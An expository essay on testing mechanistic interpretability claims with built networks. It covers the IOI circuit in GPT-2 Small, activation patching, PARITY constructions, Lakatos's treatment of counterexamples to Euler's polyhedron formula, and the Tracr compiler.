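# Deliberately constructed counterexamples as a test of interpretability claims

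## What interpretability researchers claim, and what one counterexample can refute

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, which number in the millions or billions in a language model. Nobody specifies what those weights do together, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They draw general claims from their findings, such as that networks represent concepts as directions in a space, that particular components perform particular functions, or that a certain experiment shows where a network stores a piece of information.

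One way to test such a claim is to build a network whose workings are known, by writing the weights by hand, compiling them from a program or constraining training tightly enough. Such a network is a *built network*, and the computation the builder put into it is its *planted mechanism*. The builder can check whether the claim is true of the network, and if it is false, the network is a counterexample. How much the counterexample refutes depends on the claim's logical form, which interpretability papers do not always state clearly.

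### The parts of a transformer

A neuron takes in several numbers, adds them up with different weights and outputs one number, its activation. A list of many neurons' activations is a vector, which is also a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023), which compiles written programs into transformers, describes the stream as a memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. Two kinds of component write to the stream. An *attention head* moves information between positions by taking a weighted average of information from the current position and the ones before it, then adding the result to the stream at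 the current position. An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) works within one position, sending the vector through a wide row of neurons and back to its original size. If h is the stream before a layer, the heads turn it into h′ = h + A(h), where A(h) is the sum of their outputs, and the MLP layer turns that into h″ = h′ + M(h′), leaving aside a rescaling step. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Since the vector is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to a given score.

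A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the current word being a name. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so a feature often doesn't have a neuron to itself. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a feature is a direction in activation space, and projecting the activation vector onto that direction gives the feature's strength on a given input. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. In *superposition*, a network uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat both ideas as hypotheses that hold in some settings and fail in others.

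### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store ...", it predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on 100,000 sentences of the same pattern, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average.

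The algorithm they attribute to the model is to find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They traced it to a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behavior. This circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the sentence, four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) use this information to steer three *name-mover heads* away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. In the usual layer.head numbering, the S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and the name-mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

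Much of the evidence for circuits comes from *activation patching*. Researchers run the model on one input, store the activation of a chosen component, and then run the model on a second input with the stored activation in place of the component's own (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). In the IOI task, the stored activation might come from a donor sentence in which Mary gives the milk, so that the right answer is "John". If the model now answers "John" to the original sentence too, researchers usually conclude that the patched component carries the answer. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on GPT-2 Small, patching sets of heads at the last token. The smallest set that switched the answer on more than 90% of prompts had three heads.

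Wang and colleagues mainly used a finer variant, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. When they patched the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers' attention shifted back toward the first "John", much as the proposed algorithm predicts. They also tested the whole circuit by *knockout*, replacing the output of every head outside it with an average value, and 87% of the logit difference remained. Circuit papers report this kind of agreement as *faithfulness*. The word suggests that the explanation also agrees with the computation the network performs, which matching outputs do not guarantee.

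### No answer key

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by looking for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random groups did not have this effect, but a greedy search found groups for which the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits, 87% of the model's original margin. Something outside the circuit therefore matters, at least when those heads are missing, but no complete explanation is available to compare the circuit with.

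Training produces no documentation of how a network works, so a researcher who doubts an explanation can only run more experiments of the same kind. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists distinguishing accurate explanations from artifacts of "human-imposed narratives" among the field's main challenges. Patching and knockout experiments also run an altered network, while a mechanistic claim, according to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), concerns the computation in the unmodified one. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a good score on a test does not establish that the proposed mechanism causes the behavior ("Validation is not identification"). They picked ten well-known papers, including the IOI paper, and found no section in any of them that states the assumptions behind the causal conclusions.

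In a deliberately constructed network, the mechanism is known in advance and serves as the *ground truth*. Anyone can run a patching experiment or a circuit search on the network and compare the result with that mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions two ways to build such networks: compiling a program into the weights and enforcing a chosen mechanism during training.

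### Three kinds of claim

Someone who says "attention heads have specialized jobs" could mean that no transformer can do a given task without specialized heads, that transformers trained in the ordinary way develop them, or that a head that passes some test for specialization really has the job the test indicates. A single deliberately constructed network has very different implications for each of these claims.

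A *capacity claim* is about every network that can perform a task, whether or not training would produce it. The clearest examples concern PARITY, which is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that transformers with hard attention, in which a head attends only to its top-scoring position, cannot do this for strings of arbitrary length. Transformers used in practice have soft attention, which spreads weight over all positions. Whether they could recognize PARITY was an open question until Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, specified the weights of one that does.

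Their network has two layers. Let k be the number of 1s and n the number of positions, including one extra position at the start where the network gives its answer. In the first layer, a head weights all positions equally, so its output contains the average k/n. The MLP layer compares this with a position code, which is i/n at position i, and outputs a nonzero value only at the position where i = k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the network subtracts the second head's output from the first's. For even n, the result is (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is any positive constant. This result is positive exactly when k is odd. Its sign is always correct, though the margin shrinks as strings get longer.

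That single network refutes the claim that no soft-attention transformer can recognize PARITY. A defender of the claim might object that the network's position code, i/n, is improper because it depends on the length of the whole string. Imre Lakatos catalogued similar objections in mathematics, where counterexamples have long been dismissed as not genuine members of the class. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer construction that avoids this objection because its position code does not depend on length. The paper also shows that one layer is never enough, which required a proof covering all one-layer transformers. Flipping any of the n bits in a string changes its parity, but for a one-layer transformer the average number of bits whose flip changes the output grows only about as fast as √n. In interpretability, a capacity claim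 typically has the form "every network that does this task contains that mechanism", and one network that does the task without the mechanism refutes it.

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers on PARITY, and the training failed. This is compatible with their handwritten transformer for the task. A *training claim* is about the networks that ordinary training produces, so a network with handwritten weights is relevant only if somebody shows that training produces it or networks that work the same way. For example, He and colleagues examined five more trained models with GPT-2 Small's architecture, which differ from one another only in random seed, and found that a pair of heads was enough to carry the IOI answer in each. This refutes the claim that trained models with that architecture always need at least three heads to carry the answer, which a handwritten network alone could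 not have done.

Most training claims are weaker than this. People claim only that networks usually do something, which a single exception can't refute. Testing such a claim requires counting how often it holds. For Pythia-160m, a small language model with ten public training runs that differ only in random seed, He and colleagues provide such a count. By the same 90% criterion, one head carries the IOI answer in two of the runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining run no pair is enough, and the smallest set their search found has five heads. All ten models do the task with 91 to 99% accuracy. One or two heads are therefore enough in six of the ten runs, and a standard 95% interval for the share among all runs of this recipe is about 26% to 88%. The count gives no information about other recipes.

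An *inference claim* ties a test result to a conclusion about mechanism. One example is the claim that a circuit which reproduces a behavior on its own must contain everything the model uses for that behavior. Wang and colleagues refuted it with a hypothetical network that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers yes if either of them does. If one circuit is knocked out, the other still reproduces the behavior perfectly, so it passes the faithfulness test even though it is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues thought it unlikely that training would produce such perfect duplicates, but the example still refutes the claim, because the claim covers every network on which somebody might run the test, and in this one the premise is true and the conclusion is false.

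Researchers can keep the inference by adding a condition, for instance that the network has no second route to the same output. Lin and Liu list such conditions for activation patching, including that the patch must not activate a circuit that is normally dormant. Researchers can also weaken the claim and say that the inference is usually sound for trained language models. That may well be true, but it is now a claim about how often the inference holds, and pointing out that the counterexample is artificial does not support it.

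Other claims are too weak for any counterexample to refute. In the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis that Barez and colleagues describe, directions are the best representation for all concepts, so one clear exception refutes it. The weak version covers only some concepts, so even a hundred exceptions would not refute it.

### Benchmarks and trained counterexamples

Researchers also use built networks as benchmarks, which measure how often a method is right over a collection of cases with known answers. A counterexample shows that a claim is false, but not how often a method is wrong. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, for example, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled a benchmark of 84 partly artificial transformer circuits with 163 labeled components to score how well language-model agents explain what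 each component does. A method could get all 84 right and still have a counterexample, since the collection may not include a case where the method fails.

He and colleagues measured error rates on trained models, though for a narrower question. In GPT-2 Small and five related models, they patched every subset of 14 influential heads (16,384 subsets per model) over a fixed population of 2,048 prompt pairs, so they knew exactly which subsets met a given threshold on that population. They then estimated the success rate from a sample, as is common practice. Claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their ground truth covers the effects of patching, but not which algorithm the heads carry out.

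Ordinary training sometimes produces counterexamples. One shows that heads can matter to a model even if removing them barely hurts its performance. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that do not normally move the name took over. This case cannot be dismissed as contrived, but it depends on the belief that the name movers move the name in the intact model, and the evidence for that belief comes from attention patterns and patching, which are the kind of tools being tested. In a deliberately built network the mechanism is certain, but trained models may not contain anything like it. Makelov and colleagues addressed both doubts for patches along a single direction. They built a small example in which such a patch succeeds by activating a normally dormant pathway, then found the same effect in GPT-2 Small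 on the IOI task.

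## How mathematicians respond to counterexamples: Euler's formula for polyhedra

People can usually find a way to keep a claim, or at least its wording, when faced with a counterexample. The fullest account of how they do this comes from mathematics. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), the Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) invented a classroom where a teacher and pupils argue over Euler's formula for polyhedra, and used footnotes to show which mathematicians had really taken each position. The pupils' moves are worth knowing by name because people also use them to defend claims about neural networks.

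### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. Let V, E and F be the numbers of its vertices (corners), edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a square pyramid, 5 − 8 + 5 is also 2. Leonhard Euler noticed this pattern in 1750, and the conjecture is that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron.

The teacher's proof comes from Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who published it in 1811. Imagine that the cube is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Stretching bends the edges but changes none of the counts, so removing the face just lowers the total to 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Next, draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays at 1 (for the cube, 8 − 17 + 10). Then remove the triangles one by one. Each removal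 takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total still stays at 1. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting the missing face back brings the total to 2.

Each step depends on an assumption, or lemma: that the surface will lie flat, that every diagonal cuts a face in two, and that triangles come away in only those two patterns. Lakatos calls a counterexample *global* if it refutes the conjecture and *local* if it refutes a lemma, and the same example can be both.

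A pupil soon finds a counterexample that is only local. If you remove a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube, a face disappears but no edge or vertex does, so the total drops from 1 to 0. The lemma about removing triangles is therefore false, although the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. The teacher restricts the step to triangles on the boundary, and the pupil answers with an order of removal that splits the network into two pieces. In the end the teacher claims only that *some* order keeps the total fixed. According to Lakatos, the first proof that such an order exists for the solids in question dates from 1941, 130 years after Cauchy's proof.

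### Two shapes that break the formula

Simon Lhuilier described two more damaging counterexamples in 1812–13. One is a cube with a cubic cavity inside it. Its surface consists of an outer and an inner cube, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lhuilier had seen something like it in a mineral collection, where some crystals enclosed others.

The other is a square picture frame with mitred corners. Its front and back each have four vertices around the outside and four around the opening, making 16 vertices. Each of the four bars has four faces, making 16 faces. There are 32 edges, with 12 on the front, 12 on the back and 8 running from front to back. Vertices minus edges plus faces is therefore 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

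Both shapes are global counterexamples, and both are also local, because Cauchy's first step, removing a face and stretching the rest flat, fails on them. An ordinary cube with one face removed can be stretched flat, but a frame with one face removed still runs all the way around its opening and cannot be flattened without tearing. Vertices minus edges plus faces for the frame without a face is 16 − 32 + 15 = −1, where a flattened surface should give 1. The step works only for polyhedra that would inflate into a sphere, and the frame would inflate into a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. The step fails on the cube with a cavity for a different reason, because the cube has two separate surfaces and removing a face from one leaves the other closed.

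### Surrender and monster-barring

The pupil Gamma wants to abandon the conjecture: "A single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten." Lakatos calls this *surrender*. Gamma's logic is correct, but surrender discards a formula that holds for many solids and a proof that evidently proves something about them.

Another pupil, Delta, rejects the counterexamples instead. Delta argues that the hollow cube is two polyhedra, because a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid. This is called *monster-barring*, and the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières practised it in 1890. He excluded the hollow cube by requiring that a point be able to travel over the whole surface of a polyhedron. He excluded the frame by requiring that every point in space lie on a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. The frame fails this requirement because every plane through a point inside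 its opening cuts it in two polygons. Lakatos remarks that the requirement also excludes some dented solids that have no tunnel.

Downing (2019), in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, sets out the usual complaint against defending Euler's formula by narrowing the definition of a polyhedron. If the defenders had always meant the narrower definition, they could have stated it at the start, and they have no assurance that their latest version will exclude the next counterexample. Lakatos's pupil Alpha sarcastically proposes a definition that would exclude them all, under which a polyhedron is a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. Lakatos found that Richard Baltzer had seriously suggested much the same in 1860. Nothing can refute Euler's formula under that definition, but one must count a solid's vertices, edges and faces to learn whether it is a polyhedron,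 so the formula then adds no new information about it.

### Exception-barring

The pupil Beta accepts that the frame is a polyhedron and restricts the conjecture. In *piecemeal exclusion*, each new exception leads to a new restriction. The conjecture first covers all polyhedra without cavities, then all those without cavities or tunnels. Two tetrahedra that share only an edge give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, so polyhedra with "multiple structure" have to be excluded too. Alpha then puts a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's upper face, which breaks none of these restrictions but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, believed their own list of exceptions was complete, but it lacked the paired tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel described twenty years later.

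Such lists can also exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it. Beta's rule excludes this solid because it has a tunnel, yet the solid satisfies Euler's formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2).

Beta then tries a *strategic withdrawal*, claiming the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes and seem safe from the start. The formula does hold for these, but a cube with a pyramid-shaped dent in one face also gives 9 − 16 + 9 = 2, so the formula does not depend on convexity. Adrien-Marie Legendre made the same restriction in a fine-print note to his geometry textbook, although his own proof, as Louis Poinsot observed in 1809, already covered infinitely many solids that are not convex. Legendre had restricted the formula without checking what his proof covered, which is Lakatos's main objection to both kinds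 of exception-barring.

### Monster-adjustment

One can also keep both the formula and the shape by counting the faces, edges and vertices differently. Lakatos's example is a spiky solid with 12 star-shaped faces, 30 edges and 12 vertices, for a total of −6. The pupil Rho sees its faces as 60 triangles, with 90 edges and 32 vertices, for a total of 2. In 1863, Ludwig Matthiessen also applied this *monster-adjustment* to solids with tunnels and cavities, by finding "hidden" faces and edges in them.

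Suppose, for example, that the frame has two hidden walls at two of its mitred corners. The walls use existing edges, so they add only faces, and the total becomes 16 − 32 + 18 = 2. For the cube with a cavity, two hidden edges connecting the inner cube to the outer one give 16 − 26 + 12 = 2. But only the desired answer determines how many hidden parts there are. Alpha is willing to allow both ways of counting the spiky solid, and asks why only the one that fits the formula should be accepted.

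### Lemma incorporation

The teacher accepts the frame as a polyhedron and a genuine counterexample, and asks which step of the proof it breaks. The teacher then leaves the proof unchanged and makes the failed lemma a condition of the theorem, which now covers only *simple* polyhedra, those that can be flattened once a face is removed. This method, called *lemma incorporation*, excludes the frame and the hollow cube because they fail the condition, and keeps the dented cube because it meets it.

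The small cube on top of the large one is simple in this sense, but its V − E + F is still 3. The proof fails at the second step because the upper face of the large cube is now a ring around the small one, and a single edge drawn across a ring does not cut it in two. Beta expects the teacher to require triangular faces, which would have excluded the ordinary cube. The teacher instead requires only the lemma that failed, that any diagonal cuts its face in two, and calls faces that satisfy it simply connected. The revised theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for any simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected.

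Currie (1979) gives the logical form of the change in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*. The conjecture was "for all x, if P(x) then Q(x)", where P(x) means that x is a polyhedron and Q(x) means that its total is 2. The theorem replaces P with P′, the conjunction of the conditions the proof needs. The frame does not satisfy P′, so it is no longer a counterexample.

Gamma then offers a cylinder, which has three faces (top, bottom and side), two circular edges and no vertices, for a total of 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Read literally, both conditions hold for the cylinder. It can be flattened once the bottom is removed, and it has no vertices and therefore no diagonals, so no diagonal fails to cut its face in two. The cylinder is a global but not local counterexample, because it refutes the theorem while every stated lemma holds. The theorem therefore does not follow from those lemmas, and the proof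 must have relied on an unstated assumption, for instance that every face other than a triangle has at least one diagonal. The remedy is to state this hidden lemma and add it to the conditions.

### Counting the tunnels

All of these theorems still exclude the picture frame. A later formula includes it. If the surface of a polyhedron is in one piece, its faces are simply connected and it has g tunnels, then

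V − E + F = 2 − 2g.

A polyhedron with h tunnels satisfies V − E + F = 2 − 2h, which is Euler's formula when h = 0 and gives the frame's 0 when h = 1. Sawing through the frame at one mitred corner shows why. The cut runs along four edges and four vertices and duplicates each of them, so V and E both rise by 4 and V − E stays the same. Closing the two open ends with new faces raises F by 2 and leaves a bent bar without a tunnel. Cauchy's proof applies to this bar, and its total is 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. Every tunnel therefore lowers the total by exactly 2.

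Among the other exceptions, the solid with a cavity has a total of 4 because the cavity adds a second closed surface with its own total of 2. A ring-shaped face raises the total by 1, because cutting a square ring into four ordinary faces adds four edges but only three faces. This is why the small cube on top of the large one has a total of 3. The drilled cube happens to have a total of 2 because its two ring-shaped faces raise the total by 2 and its tunnel lowers it by 2.

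Currie describes the general move as introducing a new parameter that is zero for the original cases. The parameter g makes the hidden walls' correction explicit. Both add two faces to bring the frame's total up to 2, but with g the number of tunnels determines how many faces to add, and anyone can count the tunnels without first knowing the value of V − E + F.

### When a rescue adds knowledge

This suggests a two-part test for any rescued claim. People must be able to check its new condition without first finding out whether the claim is true of the case, and the claim must then be right about cases that played no part in its revision. The tunnel formula passes both parts. For example, it correctly gives a total of −2 for a frame with two openings. Baltzer's definition fails the first part, because checking its condition means checking the claim itself. Convexity passes, but it excludes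 many solids for which the formula is true. The second part of the test resembles the standard that Lakatos later proposed for empirical science, where a research programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if not.

The type of response does not determine whether it is a good one. One pupil points out that a condition like "has at least 17 edges" would exclude the cylinder. It looks like a lemma, but it has nothing to do with the proof, and it would also exclude the cube. Even a lemma from the proof can make a theorem too narrow. If the teacher had incorporated the first version of the step that removes triangles, the theorem would have covered only the tetrahedron. When a counterexample is only local, it is better to repair the proof and leave the claim unchanged. Monster-barring is sometimes useful too. Delta's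 definition of a polyhedron as a surface began as an evasion, but it suits topologists, who care about polyhedra mainly as a way to study surfaces.

### Objections to Lakatos

Many mathematicians doubted that the method worked beyond polyhedra, where anyone can picture the counterexamples. John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who edited Lakatos's posthumous *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), added a case from analysis partly to answer this doubt. Cauchy had also offered a proof that a convergent series of continuous functions always has a continuous sum. Niels Henrik Abel pointed to sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …, whose sum jumps at x = π, and restricted himself to power series. In 1847 Philipp Seidel found the condition missing from the proof, uniform convergence. This looks like a clear example of lemma incorporation, but Currie notes that Lakatos later changed his mind and argued that Cauchy's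 theorem was true in the theory of the continuum that Cauchy was using. If so, Seidel reinterpreted the proof within another theory rather than repairing it, and the case is weaker evidence that the method is general than the book suggests.

Historians objected to Lakatos's "rational reconstruction", in which the classroom discussion presents events in a different order from the one in which they happened. Lakatos admitted this, and in one footnote called a character's historical claim false. Currie replies that the order helps with teaching, but also thinks Lakatos relied too much on history and argued too little for the rules on their merits. The order hardly matters for the catalogue of responses, since the footnotes document that real mathematicians responded in these ways.

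A more serious difficulty is that a counterexample may depend on changing what a word means. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *LAKATOS discussion*, one of Lakatos's characters maintains that the picture frame did not contradict the conjecture as people originally understood it, and became a counterexample only when they stretched the word "polyhedron" to cover it. If so, Delta had some reason to reject it. Currie finds no criterion in Lakatos for which stretching is fair, and doubts that a general one is possible. Currie suggests preferring the kind that leads to interesting new conjectures, but admits that this is hardly a satisfactory answer. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) accepts that such changes of concept can be rational, and that Euler's formula did pick out something important, the polyhedra equivalent to a sphere. It objects to Lakatos's treating proofs and refutations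 as the means by which these changes happen.

The teacher concedes that the pattern belongs mainly to young, growing theories. Interpretability is one, and its terms "feature" and "circuit" are about as well defined as "polyhedron" was in Euler's day. In an older field, the definitions may already be settled. For example, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Topologists have exact definitions of both kinds of matching, so a single space that matches continuously but not smoothly would refute the conjecture, and they could not save it by dismissing that space as a monster.

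## Tracr: compiling a written program into a transformer

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, takes a short written program and outputs the weights of a transformer that runs it, without training. It records which dimension of the residual stream holds which variable, so researchers know the mechanism built into the model down to individual coordinates.

### RASP, a language for transformer computations

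Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. RASP contains only operations that roughly correspond to a transformer's components. Its variables, called *sequence operations* (s-ops), hold one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", the built-in s-op `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. *Elementwise operations* change each value without using the other positions, as an MLP layer does. For example, `3*indices` is [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].

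Moving information between positions takes two operations, which together correspond to an attention head. The first, `select`, compares two s-ops and returns a matrix of 0s and 1s. Each row stands for a position that receives information, and each column for a position that it could come from. *Tracr* gives the example `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` on the input "abc". An entry is 1 if the column's value (0, 1 or 2) is less than the row's value (1, 0 or 2):

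```
1 0 0
0 0 0
1 1 0
```

The second operation, `aggregate`, averages an s-op's values over the positions each row selects. With this matrix and the values [10, 20, 30], the result is [10, 0, 15]. The first row selects only the 10, the second selects nothing and gets the default value 0, and the third averages 10 and 20.

### Six steps from program to weights

The main example in the paper is `frac_prevs`, which computes at every position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

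```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiler first turns the program into a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows to that node from the variables the operation uses. It then works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. With the vocabulary {x, y} and at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1 and `frac_prevs` can be 0, ⅓, ½, ⅔ or 1.

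In the third step, the compiler translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become small MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categorical values and as piecewise linear approximations for numerical ones. A selector becomes the part of an attention head that determines where to attend, and the matching `aggregate` becomes the part that determines what to copy and where to write it.

Attention in a transformer is soft, so the compiler must make it imitate a matrix of 0s and 1s. It gives selected positions a score of 1 and all others 0, except that a marker at the start of the input usually gets ½. It then multiplies the scores by 100. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so if a row selects three tokens, each gets almost exactly ⅓ and the start marker gets about e⁻⁵⁰/3. If a row selects nothing, the start marker has the highest score and gets nearly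 all the attention, so the head outputs a default value. Tracr therefore requires a start marker on every input.

The fourth step assigns the pieces to layers so that each one comes after everything it depends on. The compiler uses rules of thumb, and the result sometimes has more layers than necessary. The fifth step gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, which it keeps through the whole network. A categorical variable takes one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0s elsewhere (a *one-hot* encoding), while a numerical variable takes a single dimension. Finally, the compiler converts everything into the weight matrices of an ordinary transformer.

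### Following one input through the model

The compiled `frac_prevs` model in the paper has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Six dimensions encode the token (a, b, c, x, the start marker or a padding marker), five encode the position, and one always holds the value 1. The last two start out empty and are reserved for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

Take the input "x a c x", preceded by the start marker. At the "a", the dimensions for token a, position 1 and the constant each contain a 1, and the rest contain 0. The model always starts with an attention layer, which changes nothing here because the program's first step doesn't need attention. The first MLP layer then writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is "x". The second attention layer averages `is_x` over the current and earlier positions, excluding the start marker. At the "c", it puts a weight of ⅓ on each of "x", "a" and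 "c" and writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3. The second MLP layer changes nothing, and the model reads its output from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

| Variable | Layer that writes it | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | second attention | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

A second program sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts how many others in the list are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted order, and then moves the number there. For the list 3, 5, 4, 2, the counts are 1, 3, 2 and 0. To count w smaller numbers, the compiled model uses an attention head that divides its attention equally between their positions and the start marker. The head copies a value of 1 from the marker and 0 from the other positions, so it outputs 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer converts this to w. For the 5, the head outputs ¼ and the MLP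 layer computes 4 − 1 = 3.

### Compressing a compiled model

Trained networks don't reserve a dimension for every variable. To see what happens when dimensions are scarce, Tracr's developers compressed compiled models into a smaller residual stream. Every layer reads from and writes to this stream through a single matrix, and they trained only that matrix. The training penalized wrong outputs and any difference between the layers' outputs and those of the original model.

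The `frac_prevs` model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and got worse below 6. With 8 dimensions, the matrix mostly kept separate dimensions for token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. It dropped tokens a, b and c, which the program doesn't need to tell apart. The position indices were in superposition, which does little harm because only one index is active at each position. The directions for token x and `is_x` also overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not separate the features the program needs from the others in this way.

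After compression, the sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same vectors as the original's. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed around 0.8. The developers traced the difference to the variable for each number's target position. The compiled model has a separate dimension for every possible position, while the compressed one used a single dimension and apparently stored the position as a number.

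The compressed model therefore produced the right outputs, but an intermediate value had changed form even though the training penalized such changes. Anyone still using the original annotations as ground truth would mark a correct description of the compressed model as wrong. Researchers who train a network to implement a known circuit have to guard against the same problem.

### What a failed or passed test means

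Compiled models are well suited to refuting inference claims. For example, the `frac_prevs` model is a counterexample to the claim that a network uses every property a probe (a small classifier trained to predict the property) can read from its activations. A probe could tell "a" from "c" perfectly at every layer, because each has its own dimension, but nothing the model computes depends on the difference.

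Whole methods can fail in the same way. If a method is supposed to recover the mechanism of any transformer and gets `frac_prevs` wrong, it is not generally reliable. Its defenders could reply that it was meant only for trained networks, and *Tracr* concedes that some methods might rely on features that compiled models lack. Lakatos called this kind of reply exception-barring. It is reasonable if the defenders can name the missing feature and check for it in the networks they care about. Otherwise, it protects the method from any test on a compiled model.

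Passing is much weaker evidence, and Tracr's developers call it "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Compiled models are easy to read because each feature has its own dimension, so a method that only inspects one dimension at a time would pass on `frac_prevs` and could fail on any model with superposition. Rotating the residual stream would remove this particular aid to interpretation without changing what the model computes.

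Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover RASP programs from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. The test networks came from the same compiler as the training networks, and Thurnherr and Riesen note that the weights have a simple form, so the success rate is not evidence that the decompiler would work on a network with ordinary trained weights.

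Larger collections of programs make it harder for a method to pass by luck, but they don't remove this limitation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two such collections, with 121 and 86 RASP programs.

### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Tracr reserves space for every variable and also leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the residual vector before a component uses it. A compiled model often stores a number as the size of one coordinate, such as ⅓ for `frac_prevs`, and rescaling would change that number depending on the other coordinates. Most of the weights are zero because each component is connected only to the variables it uses, whereas almost every weight in a trained network is nonzero.

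RASP can't express everything that attention heads do. Its selectors are all-or-nothing and its outputs are definite values, while language models output probabilities. For example, the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small raise the score of one name without determining the answer, and RASP has no direct equivalent.

Tracr also forbids programs from combining two selectors with "or". If a head adds the scores of two selectors, positions that satisfy both get 2 and positions that satisfy only one get 1. Once the compiler multiplies the scores by 100, the positions with a 2 receive all the attention, which gives "and". For "or", all of these positions would need the same score, and the paper proves that this is impossible in a single head except for very restricted selectors. A program can avoid the restriction by first building a variable for every pair of values, but this requires many more dimensions.

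Even simple programs can compile into very large transformers. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) reports trying to use Tracr to build a transformer that solves logic puzzles, then writing a new tool instead. In Tracr, with inputs of up to n tokens, each variable that holds a position takes n dimensions, and an operation on two such variables needs an MLP layer with on the order of n³ parameters. For n = 1,000, that is about a billion parameters for one line of code.

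### Newer compilers

*ALTA* (2024) presents a language and compiler that add loops by compiling to transformers whose layers share weights. Its developers used it to build transformers that compute parity and addition with algorithms that work on inputs of any length. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) further trained a pretrained language model to implement three RASP algorithms. They did not write the weights directly, but they could afterwards decode one subspace of the residual stream into the program's variables.

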